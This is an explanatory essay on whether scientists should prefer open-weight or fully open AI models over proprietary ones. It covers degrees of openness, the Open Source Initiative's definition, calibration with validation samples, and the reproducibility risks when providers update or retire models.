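# Open versus proprietary AI models in scientific research: the ethical case and its limits

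## Open, open-weight and proprietary models in research

Scientists use AI language models to sort and label data, run experiments on the models themselves, and get help with code and prose. Anyone can download and keep a copy of some models. Others are proprietary and run only on their owner's service, which outsiders reach through a website or a paid connection. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that science should prefer downloadable models, because readers have to take a result on trust when they cannot examine the tool behind it. Others reply that proprietary models are more accurate, easier to use or sometimes safer.

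Researchers use both proprietary and downloadable models heavily. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examines 74,029 papers on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8% used at least one proprietary model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 53.6% used at least one downloadable model. Biomedical research relies much more heavily on proprietary models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), commercial models on company servers account for 77.7% of 8,931 model mentions, and downloadable models for 12.2%. The first study counts papers and the second counts mentions, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain it.

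### What a language model is, and how much of it a researcher sees

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a common fragment of one. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) examines the components of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. The model turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, passes the lists through twelve blocks of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

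The weights are the numbers that this arithmetic uses. Training sets them automatically, adjusting them over an enormous body of text to improve the model's predictions. A further round of training on narrower material, called fine-tuning, prepares the model for particular tasks such as answering questions. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI put online in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

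A chat window shows the user's text and the reply, but almost nothing of the procedure that produces the reply. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what that procedure may include besides the language model: a system prompt (instructions that the provider puts before the user's text), output filters, web search, a memory of the user's earlier conversations, and even several models at once.

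An API, which lets a program send text to a hosted model and receive its answer, gives researchers a bit more access. They can send thousands of texts automatically, can often request a snapshot (one exact, dated version of the model), and may have some control over how randomly the model picks words. Some providers also return the probabilities of the words in the answer. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no proprietary model released after GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives the probability of a word the researcher chooses, and those two are no longer available.

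That limit matters when designing experiments. For example, a researcher might use a story in which Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's text fits the physical world, the researcher compares the probability of "leaves", which is odd but would work, with that of "water", which would not. A chat window shows only the word the software picked. Asking the model to state its probabilities does not help, because the figures it writes may not match the ones it computed. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can read both probabilities directly, along with all the intermediate numbers inside the model.

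Downloading a model also shifts control from the provider to the user. The provider of a hosted model can update its filters, monitor its use, cut off a customer or shut it down, but can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats this as a reason for care before release, since the developer cannot take the model back. For researchers, this is also much of the appeal, because the provider cannot change their copy.

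### Degrees of openness

In 2023 Irene Solaiman proposed a scale that much of the later literature uses. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, the scale has six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds a level at which customers can fine-tune a model through the API without ever holding the weights. Leaving out models that never leave the company, and staged release, which describes a timetable more than a kind of access, the scale looks like this with a model at each level:

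| Degree of openness | What the researcher gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | A website or app | ChatGPT in a browser |
| API access | Automatic requests and some settings | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | The same, plus further training on the researcher's own examples | GPT-5 (OpenAI; base version due for retirement in December 2026) |
| Open weights | Weights, tokenizer and the code to run the model | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
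| Fully open | All of that, plus training data, training code and intermediate versions | Olmicro (Ai2) |

Retirement, in the third row, means that the provider shuts down a model version, so nobody can query it any more. Deprecation is the notice the provider gives beforehand.

The last row differs from the others in scale as well as openness. On 30 November 2026, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, a set of five small models for people who study how language models learn. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 intermediate versions (checkpoints), most of them saved every 1,000 training steps, so that researchers can look for when an ability appears. The largest model has 2.7 billion parameters (for present purposes, weights), about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ai2's *Olmo 3* presents the institute's flagship model family as traceable back to its training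 data.

Some releases fall between two categories. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives the example of Nemotron, a model family from the chip maker NVIDIA that comes with much, but not all, of its training data. People also disagree about labels. Stoltz and colleagues call gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025, open-weight, while *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls them "partially open". Open-weight seems the better term, since anyone can download and run gpt-oss.

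### What the Open Source Initiative asks for

Developers and journalists often call all downloadable models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a separate definition for AI to settle what the phrase should mean. It names four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to release three things:

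- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered and processed the data;
- "data information", meaning a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item does not oblige a developer to release all the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that they may legally pass on, and they must say where to find data that is public or for sale. They may withhold data that they cannot share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail. Critics of the definition wanted developers to release all the data without exception, since nobody can fully reproduce or inspect the system without it.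 The Initiative answered that such a rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from fields like medicine. A model can therefore meet the definition without being fully open in the sense of the table.

Even so, few models get there. When volunteers tried the definition out on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, because they lacked required components, came with incompatible legal terms, or both. The well-known releases since then have done no better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. (The ten points Mozilla prints next to this finding come from the Initiative's older definition for software, which does not mention training data. The requirement is in the AI definition.)

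Most "open" models are open-weight, and their developers do not release the training data. The label also matters outside research, because models under an open source licence may be exempt from some reporting duties under the EU's AI Act, as Stoltz and colleagues point out. This gives companies a reason to use the term loosely.

### Instrument, object of study, assistant

How much any of this matters to a scientist depends on what the model is for.

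Suppose a political scientist has 50,000 parliamentary speeches and wants to know how often each party presents climate policy as a threat to jobs. Reading them all would take months, so she writes an instruction, has a model label every speech, and counts the labels. This is called annotation. The model is used as a measuring instrument, so its errors carry over into the finding. To measure those errors, she has people label a few hundred of the speeches, called the validation sample, and compares their labels with the model's.

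For their own study, Dong and colleagues used Gemma4-31B-it, one of Google's downloadable models, to extract the names of all the models in the 74,029 papers, which yielded 689,588 mentions. They checked 425 of the extracted models by hand, in 100 papers, and found 94.6% accuracy. A second full run with a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with the first 96.7% of the time. Because downloaded weights don't change, another team can run the same papers through the same model in five years' time. Gemma's training data matters less for this purpose, because the hand check measures the errors whatever their cause.

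The literature often confuses re-execution with replication. Re-execution means running the original experiment again with the same data, code and model, such as labelling the same speeches with the same instruction and model snapshot. If the labels come out very differently, something in the original was unstable or undocumented. Replication means testing the same claim with new data or a different model, say on speeches from another parliament. A failure to replicate casts doubt on the claim itself. When a provider retires a model, nobody can re-execute the experiment, but anyone can still try to replicate it. Terminology varies between papers. Dong and colleagues use "reproducibility" for re-execution alone, and state that they do not examine whether the claims are falsifiable. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on retired models "can no longer be replicated", though what is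 lost is the ability to re-execute it.

In other studies, the model itself is the object of study. Suppose a team tests a chatbot for bias by asking it to rate the same job application under different names. If the ratings differ, the team has shown that the product can behave this way, and Michaelov and colleagues accept a proprietary model as sufficient for that kind of existence proof. They also argue that researchers asking how AI affects the public should generally study the systems that the public uses, most of which are proprietary. But the team cannot tell from this experiment whether the difference came from the language model, the hidden system prompt or a filter. With downloaded weights, it can test the language model alone.

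Finding out why the model learned the bias is harder and usually requires a fully open model. Ai2 describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then tested targeted fixes. In Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, researchers looked for the source of a model's social reasoning and found that dialogue-rich writing about people's dealings with one another had an outsized influence. Ai2 makes these models and the articles advertise them, but an outsider could not do either study on a model whose training data is secret.

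The third use is as an assistant. Stoltz and colleagues cite a survey in which sociologists who used such tools mostly wanted help with grammar, paraphrasing, and writing or debugging code. Suppose the political scientist asks Claude for a script that joins her speeches to election results. Her colleagues can read, run and test the script without using Claude, and it would still work if Anthropic retired the model. Michaelov and colleagues make the same allowance for mathematical proofs and other one-off solutions that people can verify. Openness matters least here, provided that somebody checks the output. The allowance no longer applies when the assistant makes decisions that no script records. If Claude goes through the speeches itself and removes those it judges to be duplicates, it is measuring again, and she needs to treat it as an instrument.

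### Price, local deployment and licences

Three other properties often get mixed up with openness.

Openness and price are separate. Open weights cost nothing to download, but someone has to pay for the computers that run them. Willison (2026) noted in July that seven companies were already offering Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and that most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. OpenAI lets people use a limited version of ChatGPT for free, but they see no more of its workings than paying customers do.

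Local deployment means running a model on machines that the researcher or the institution controls. Open weights permit this but do not always make it practical. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers the model for download, but the files are very large. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts them at about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits, which is still far more than a single consumer machine can handle. Smaller models are more practical to run locally. Willison has run one with 106 billion parameters on a laptop, and in the papers that Dong and colleagues examined, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters make up 44% of the open-weight mentions with a known size.

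A laboratory that wants the biggest models will mostly use a hosted open-weight model, which a third party runs and the researcher reaches over the internet. Michaelov and colleagues think this solves the problem of shifting versions, and some hosts also return probabilities. This seems right only if the host serves the weights unaltered, since compression, as they point out, can change a model's behaviour. The researcher's text also still goes to the host's computer, which matters a great deal when the text is confidential.

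The last is the licence. A permissive licence lets people use, change and pass on what they have received, but it doesn't cover what the developer kept back. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, and described the training data as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. By contrast, the Open Source Initiative's volunteers thought that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably meet its definition if just their legal terms changed. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. This clause is unlikely to affect a university department, but it is incompatible with the freedom to use a system for any purpose without permission. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling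 the model "open weight" and not open source.

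## The argument that scientists should prefer open models

The case for open models took shape in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 with a hundred-page report that gave almost no technical detail. In *Why open-source generative AI models are an ethical way forward for science*, published in *Nature*, Spirling (2023) asked governments to fund open models for research through large shared projects, like CERN in particle physics. ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement* summarises the underlying complaint that outsiders cannot inspect companies' models or know which documents they were trained on, and that the companies may change the data or their business plans at any time.

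The same month, Rogers (2023), in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, addressed younger colleagues in natural language processing whose reviewers might ask why GPT-4 was missing from their papers. A baseline is the existing system against which a paper compares its own, and Rogers wanted reviewers to stop expecting a closed one. Several comments in scientific journals followed. None of the authors numbers the steps, but most of what they say about checking fits this argument:

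1. Scientists owe other people the means to check their claims.
2. Checking a claim that rests on a model requires access to the model.
3. Proprietary models deny that access.
4. So a scientist who uses one needs a justification.

### Where the duty comes from

Scientists' duty to let others check their work is much older than language models. Before turning to AI, *Considering the Ethics of Large Machine Learning Models in the Chemical Sciences* (Spotte-Smith, 2025) summarises four norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942. Communism, sometimes called communalism, means that findings belong to the whole community. Universalism means that colleagues judge a claim by the evidence, not by who makes it. Disinterestedness means that scientists work for knowledge, not private gain. Organised scepticism means that the community examines claims before accepting them.

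Organised scepticism supports the duty most directly, since colleagues cannot examine a claim without access to what it rests on. Universalism supports it too. If a result depends on a company having left its model unchanged between March and June, readers have to take the company's word for it, so their judgement of the result depends on who is speaking. *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (Crockett, 2026) cites Merton in a passage objecting that chief executives control the models and have different goals from scientists. That objection goes beyond checking and is closer to disinterestedness, and it would stand even if the companies published everything.

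These norms are ideals, and scientists often fall short of them. Spotte-Smith asks what scientist presents every finding without omission. Scientists also make deliberate exceptions. Vilhuber writes *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* as the data editor of a learned society in economics, whose job is to verify that other people can reproduce published results. Authors who cannot share their data must describe how someone else could get access, and the editors often test that route. Research on tax records still counts as science, even though few people may see the records. So scientists can depart from the norms for a good reason, provided they state it.

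### What kind of access checking takes

How much access to a model someone needs depends on the claim they are checking. A colleague who doubts the political scientist's labels for her 50,000 speeches can test them on a fresh validation sample without access to the model. That may be enough if the claim is about political parties.

A claim about the model itself is different, and here Rogers is at her most persuasive. Take a paper whose authors report that their new method beats GPT-4. To credit the method, they have to know that GPT-4 isn't already doing something similar. They also have to rule out that the difference comes from the size of the model or the amount of training data, and that either system had seen the test questions. Outsiders knew none of this about GPT-4. Its score showed that some unspecified mixture of methods and data could reach that level, which is worth knowing,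 but it could not serve as a point of comparison. (Michaelov and colleagues later worked through such cases one by one.)

Arnault Chatelain, a doctoral student in economics, co-wrote a paper on large language models (LLMs), *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (Ollion, Shen and colleagues, 2024). In *Is generative AI a winning tool for research?*, an interview with Polytechnique Insights, Chatelain points out that researchers cannot fully explain a model's results even when they have the code. Open models make some new checks possible, but openness doesn't make a model easy to understand.

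Anyone with an API account can query a proprietary model today, so it is too blunt to say that such models "deny" access. But customers cannot look inside the model or count on it being available later. Dong and colleagues count a third of the papers that use closed models as relying on at least one version that the provider has since shut down. Rogers allows that companies have legitimate reasons for shutting down old versions, such as giving attackers fewer targets and having less old code to maintain. But those reasons conflict with the needs of anyone studying the model.

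The meaning of "open" has also loosened since 2023. Rogers called a model open only if people could download it, run it offline and pass it on, and the developer documented the training data for each version. By that standard gpt-oss, whose training data OpenAI described in a single phrase, is closed. Spirling suggested BLOOM as an example of an open model. The company Hugging Face built it with more than a thousand volunteers and some French public money. Spirling also thought that scientists might need to be cautious about releasing such models to the public, so an "open" model did not have to be open to everyone. Citing these texts in favour of any model with downloadable weights stretches their meaning.

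### A ban, a presumption or a tie-break

Even if using a proprietary model needs a justification, the standard can be strict or lenient. Suppose the political scientist tests two models on a validation sample of 400 speeches. The proprietary model matches the human labels 93% of the time and the open model 90%. Under a ban on proprietary models, she uses the open one. Under a presumption in favor of open models, she starts with the open one and may switch if she gives a good reason, for instance that the gap is real and large enough to change her finding. With 400 speeches, a three-point gap could well be due to chance. If openness matters only when models perform equally well, she uses the proprietary model and doesn't have to justify her choice.

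Spotte-Smith comes closest to calling for a ban, concluding that common general-purpose models are "essentially incompatible with the moral practice of chemistry" on grounds that include environmental harm, labour conditions and prejudice in the output. The examples include DeepSeek-R1 and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, so a chemist who accepts the argument can't comply by switching from ChatGPT to an open-weight chatbot. Spotte-Smith finds fewer problems with models made specifically for chemistry. Spotte-Smith also refuses to weigh harms against benefits, because chemists often can't tell in advance what a new substance will do, and because the benefits of chemistry tend to be spread widely while the harms fall on a few communities.

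Crockett's position is nearly as strict, and it does depend on openness. Crockett argues that social scientists can "insist on using open-source models with transparent documentation", and that they cannot build robust and reproducible science on opaque, unstable models.

Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) state the presumption in favor of open models in their title, *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. Chatelain describes the proposal as using open models by default and proprietary ones only when absolutely necessary. Stoltz and colleagues similarly advise researchers to "start open", which leaves room to switch to a proprietary model later.

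A presumption in favor of open models would clearly allow a proprietary one in some cases. One is when the study is about a commercial product, since Rogers calls independent analysis of such systems "strictly necessary". Another is when no open model does the task well enough, if the author shows this on a validation sample. A model's popularity is a bad reason to use it. Rogers describes a cycle in which authors include the model that everyone is talking about because they expect reviewers to want it, and reviewers who keep seeing it come to think it indispensable.

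Rogers is hard to place on this scale. Rogers writes that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" for the purposes of scientific publication, which sounds like a ban, but proposes a much milder rule. Reviewers may not require a closed model as a baseline, though authors may still include one. Rogers also accepts that a closed model may be good enough for engineers who just need something that works. The rule has had some success. Michaelov and colleagues note that ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for conferences in the field, advises reviewers not to ask for closed baselines.

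*Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) has the mildest wording. It recommends "prioritizing open models" together with standard reporting. This means at least using openness as a tie-break, but it doesn't specify how much accuracy a researcher should give up for openness. Crockett, one of the paper's four authors, has therefore recommended both insisting on open models and prioritising them in the same year. Crockett, McLoughlin and Spirling also co-wrote *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* with Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, which suggests that they expect proprietary models to stay in use and want researchers to report on them properly.

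Of the three, a presumption in favor of open models fits the premises best. A ban on proprietary models would be too strict, because scientists already accept data that can't be checked when there is a good reason for it. If researchers owe others the means to check their work, they should be willing to make some sacrifice to provide it, so a tie-break that applies only when openness requires no sacrifice is too weak.

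### What researchers have done since

Researchers now use open-weight models much more than they did, though the argument may have had little to do with it. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles and found 157,446 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. Papers that use only one family of models are the most telling, since their authors picked a tool instead of comparing several. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these papers used an open-weight family and 44.2% used OpenAI's GPT family, down from 80.9% in 2023.

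Half of the open-weight choices were Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, while Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% of the single-family papers in 2025 to 8.6%. One would expect most open families to gain if researchers had been converted to openness. After adjusting for factors such as date and field, Dunivin estimates that papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model 37.1% of the time, against 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. They used other open-weight models less often, at 15.0% against 18.5%. Dunivin concludes that platforms, markets and geopolitics explain the change better than a general turn to open science. The figures fit that reading, though they don't measure individual authors' motives.

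Dunivin's own choices are a fair example of how a careful researcher mixes tools. Dunivin used OpenAI's Codex, a proprietary assistant, to draft a list of model names, then verified and extended it by hand. To label passages, where errors would carry into the results, Dunivin used a DeepSeek model and compared its labels with 150 that people had assigned.

### Training data and borrowed authority

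Two of the complaints against proprietary models have little to do with checking. One is about how companies obtained the training data. Rogers mentions lawsuits over code and art, and "unethically sourced" labels. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) lists mass scraping without consent, underpaid workers and private data among practices that fall below the ethical standards of research disciplines. A psychologist who collected people's private messages without asking would be in serious trouble with an ethics board. It would seem odd to let the same psychologist buy access to a model that a company trained on such messages.

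Scientists are among the people whose work the companies take. An illustration in *Generative AI Poses Ethical Challenges for Open Science* (Acion, Rajngewerc and colleagues, 2023) shows a cheerful researcher, with the words "Open Science" below her, carrying a laptop that trails a stream of data. Behind her, two hands labelled "Generative Artificial Intelligence" are grabbing the stream. The group, from Argentina and Uruguay, began discussing the subject after an ethics panel at a Latin American AI meeting in March 2023, according to Rajngewerc and Ación (2023), in *Generative AI poses ethical challenges to Open Science*. The worry has grown since. Strasser (2026), in *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, fears that AI will scrape and recombine open data faster than the people who collected it can publish their own analyses.

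This complaint applies to open-weight models too. If a developer scraped the web without permission, publishing the weights afterwards doesn't change that. Even fully open models can have the problem. EleutherAI, a non-profit, trained its Pythia models on The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection that it also published. Stoltz and colleagues note that EleutherAI no longer offers The Pile for download because of copyright issues. The Pile now has a successor, The Common Pile. Because the data were public, outsiders could see what was in them. They can't do that with a secret training set, which may well be worse. Answering the complaint requires training models on text that people agreed to share, and a model can be open without that.

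The complaint also depends on the premise that using a product is wrong if its maker acted wrongly in making it. This premise is easier to defend when the user pays the maker. API fees go to the company that did the scraping, while a free download earns it nothing directly, so the complaint is slightly weaker against using open weights.

The other complaint is that scientists lend their authority to commercial products. Rogers quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doesn't expect Coca-Cola to reveal its formula but won't give it "scientific credibility for alleged advances that we know nothing about". When every paper in a field uses GPT-4 as its baseline, readers learn to treat GPT-4 as the standard. Researchers may also end up doing the company's work for it. If they publish a chatbot's prejudiced answers, the company can patch those answers, possibly before the paper appears,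 without fixing the underlying cause. Rogers's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which added terms for gender and identity at random to make its pictures look more diverse.

Here open weights help more, because a reported flaw remains in the copies people have already downloaded, so others can examine it. But a company still gains the authority, since a methods section that names Qwen or gpt-oss is good publicity for Alibaba or OpenAI. According to ChemistryViews's summary of Spirling, free models from companies leave science relying on corporate benevolence, which can end. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 openly and then restricted access to GPT-3. This is why Spirling wanted scientists to build their own models, and downloading someone else's does not meet that aim.

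### The closed instruments science already has

A geneticist doesn't need the blueprints of a sequencing machine to publish a genome, and economists have run regressions in commercial software for decades. If scientists may use these closed tools, why not a closed language model?

Vilhuber partly shares this view. Many of the tools economists use are proprietary, some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and journals have learned to verify work that depends on them. Vilhuber sees using a language model through a commercial provider as an extension of that practice that makes old difficulties worse. Stoltz and colleagues complain that OpenAI's interests are not those of scientists, but concede in a footnote that the same is true of most proprietary software. A related objection is that researchers had accepted uninspected training data for ten years before anyone complained about ChatGPT.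 Rogers replies that an old problem is still a problem, and that a field that ignores it will have more to fix later. But this reply works only if the earlier tolerance was a mistake, and in the case of sequencing machines it wasn't.

Scientists can trust a closed sequencing machine because they can calibrate it. The laboratory runs DNA whose sequence it already knows and counts the errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the general form of a measurement as

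z = g(q, s, e) + ε

where z is the reading, q the quantity of interest, s and e the circumstances of the measurement (such as the sample and the surroundings), and ε the error. To calibrate is to feed in known values of q and see what z comes out. Nobody has to know what g looks like inside.

A validation sample does the same for annotation. If people label 400 speeches drawn at random and the model agrees with 93% of their labels, then its agreement across all 50,000 speeches is very probably within about two and a half points of 93%, regardless of how the model works internally. This is a strong reply to the claim that using a closed model always means taking the result on trust. However, the estimate covers only these speeches, this instruction and this version of the model, so it would not apply to speeches from another country's parliament.

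The analogy starts to fail when the provider changes the model. This replaces g, so the calibration record describes the old function. Physical instruments also drift, which is why laboratories recalibrate them, and the political scientist can likewise rerun her 400 speeches with each new batch. But if the new labels disagree with those in her published paper, she may be unable to return to the old model to find out why. By contrast, a licensed copy of a statistics package will usually still run after the vendor stops supporting it.

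A second difference is whether the quantity being measured is defined independently of the tool. Physicists define temperature without reference to any particular thermometer. Statisticians define a regression coefficient by a formula, so anyone who distrusts one company's program can compute the same number with another. But no formula defines whether a text "presents climate policy as a threat to jobs". *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) argues that two learned models can predict equally well and still measure different things, because each has its own learned rule for turning text into a number.

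*Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) gives the example of researchers looking for texts that pass moral judgement on people in authority. A model that simply reacts to words like "president" will label every outraged text that mentions one, even when the outrage is about something else. It will still agree with human coders wherever the president is the target, so it will look excellent if the validation sample consists mostly of such texts. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) concludes that agreement alone can never expose this error. The remedy in both papers is called grain calibration. Researchers start with one prompt for the whole concept and another that splits it into clauses, then adjust the clauses to narrow the gap in performance between the two. This seems to need only prompts and labels, so it should work on a proprietary model too.

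Asking the model the same question ten times reduces random error but not systematic bias. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends independent measurement with a different instrument, ideally one that works on a different physical principle. A second language model is a different instrument, but it was probably trained on much of the same internet text and may share the first one's mistakes, so a human reader is a better check.

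Another problem is that a language model may have been trained on the test material, which inflates its score. This contamination has no parallel in DNA sequencing, because a sequencing machine cannot have been exposed to the reference DNA beforehand. Rogers points out that one careless colleague can spoil a public test for a company's later models by submitting it to that company's service, if the service keeps customers' text. Freshly labelled speeches that nobody has published are fairly safe, but well-known public tests are not, so a researcher using one would want to search the training data.

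Open weights remove only the first of these differences. A downloaded model can still be right for the wrong reasons, and it can still have been trained on the test data. Even the first difference returns if nobody keeps a copy of the model. Vilhuber warns that large models exceed the storage limits of most academic archives, and that Hugging Face, the site where most people get them, gives no formal guarantee of keeping them. A researcher who uses a dated snapshot of a proprietary model and a fresh validation sample shouldn't need an elaborate justification, because they are in much the same position as the geneticist, at least until the provider retires the snapshot.

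None of this helps when the model is the object of study. Researchers then want to explain why the model behaves as it does, and calibration shows only how far to trust its output.

### Rigour first

The biologist Casey Greene objects to the tendency among supporters of open science to prioritize "open" over "science". Strasser quotes Greene as saying that "rigorous is the goal and open is how we get there". Strasser, who has spent a career in open science as a tool builder, funder and adviser, admits to having been a bit fanatical about it and now agrees with Greene.

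This order has awkward results for both sides when applied to language models. A researcher who labels 50,000 speeches with an open model and never checks any labels has gained very little from the openness. A colleague who uses a proprietary model and reports its errors carefully has done the more rigorous study. But others must also be able to check the error rate she reports. She can publish the human labels, the instruction and the model's answers, which will satisfy most readers. A reader who suspects that she tried twenty instructions and reported the best will want to run the model.

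Greene's order is compatible with the four-step argument, which starts from checking and treats openness as a way to make checking possible. It counts against treating openness as proof of quality. It also helps explain why a presumption is more sensible than a ban, since scientists can replace a means when something else serves the goal better.

Strasser still sees good reasons to use open models, some of which are not about rigour. Fernando Pérez of the University of California, Berkeley, whom Strasser quotes, calls the biggest commercial models "complete overkill" for many real tasks and wants researchers to control their own tools. Strasser concedes that running a model locally takes know-how and hardware, and that anyone used to Claude Opus 5.5 may be reluctant to give it up. But Pérez does not want the future of science to consist of paying a subscription to any one company, "no matter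 how good their tools are".

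## Re-running a study after the model has changed or gone

Suppose a reviewer asks the political scientist to label her 50,000 speeches again, eighteen months after she labelled them with a proprietary model. She still has the speeches, the instruction and the script. But the provider may have updated the model, which could change the labels, or retired it, which would leave her unable to repeat the labelling. Even if the same snapshot is still running, rounding in the computer's calculations may change a few labels, a problem that also affects downloaded models.

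### Updates under the same name

The best-known evidence on updates is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on the same questions. When the models were asked whether numbers were prime, using 500 primes and 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March but 23.4% in June. On questions that required combining several facts, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%.

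Zou said in *Scientific American*'s "Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time" that it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse, though some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan and Kapoor disputed the interpretation that ChatGPT had become dumber. A model gets its capabilities from the long and expensive first round of training, which companies don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it changes which of those capabilities appear in response to a given prompt, so behaviour should vary a lot while capability stays much the same. They also found that the first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" when asked whether a number was prime would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers on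 the same snapshots, the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", the June one nearly always guessed "composite", and neither was really checking for divisors.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the accuracy figures above come from that revised version. In it, the March GPT-4 gets about 70% of the composites right, which is hard to reconcile with guessing "prime" nearly every time. The choice of numbers may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range where more than half of the composites are even and so easy to spot.

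The objection is right about capability, but it doesn't help the political scientist much, because her labels depend on the model's behaviour. If an update changes how the model interprets her instruction, the labels change, even if some other wording might bring the old ones back. The objection matters more to someone who has published the claim that GPT-4 can't do a certain task. If the claim is based on one prompt and one snapshot, the next round of fine-tuning may overturn it.

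Researchers can avoid most of this by requesting a dated snapshot. If they request a model by its general name, they get whichever version the provider currently uses as the default. Michaelov and colleagues add that OpenAI has not always announced its changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI promises not to change dated snapshots in ways that affect the output. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) wanted to test that promise in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, but too few of the studies they examined had recorded a snapshot. Dong and colleagues warn that a cloud company or a reseller may offer a different version, or even a different model, under the same name.

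### Retirement

In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was shutting down Codex, a model for writing program code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported that, after widespread criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would continue to support Codex for researchers. Researchers had to apply, OpenAI decided who qualified, and access was for a limited time only.

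Providers now give more notice. The dates below are a selection from those that Dong and colleagues collected, mostly from the providers' own pages.

| Version | Released | Shut down | Months in service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | about March 2022 | March 2023 | about 12 | 3 days |
| GPT-4, first snapshot | March 2023 | March 2026 | 36 | 33 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 | 6 months |
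| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 | nearly 4 months |
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | July 2025 | 4½ | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 | 2 months |
| GPT-5, first snapshot | August 2025 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 | 6 months |

A journal article can easily spend a year in review, so a short-lived model version may be unavailable by the time a study that used it is published.

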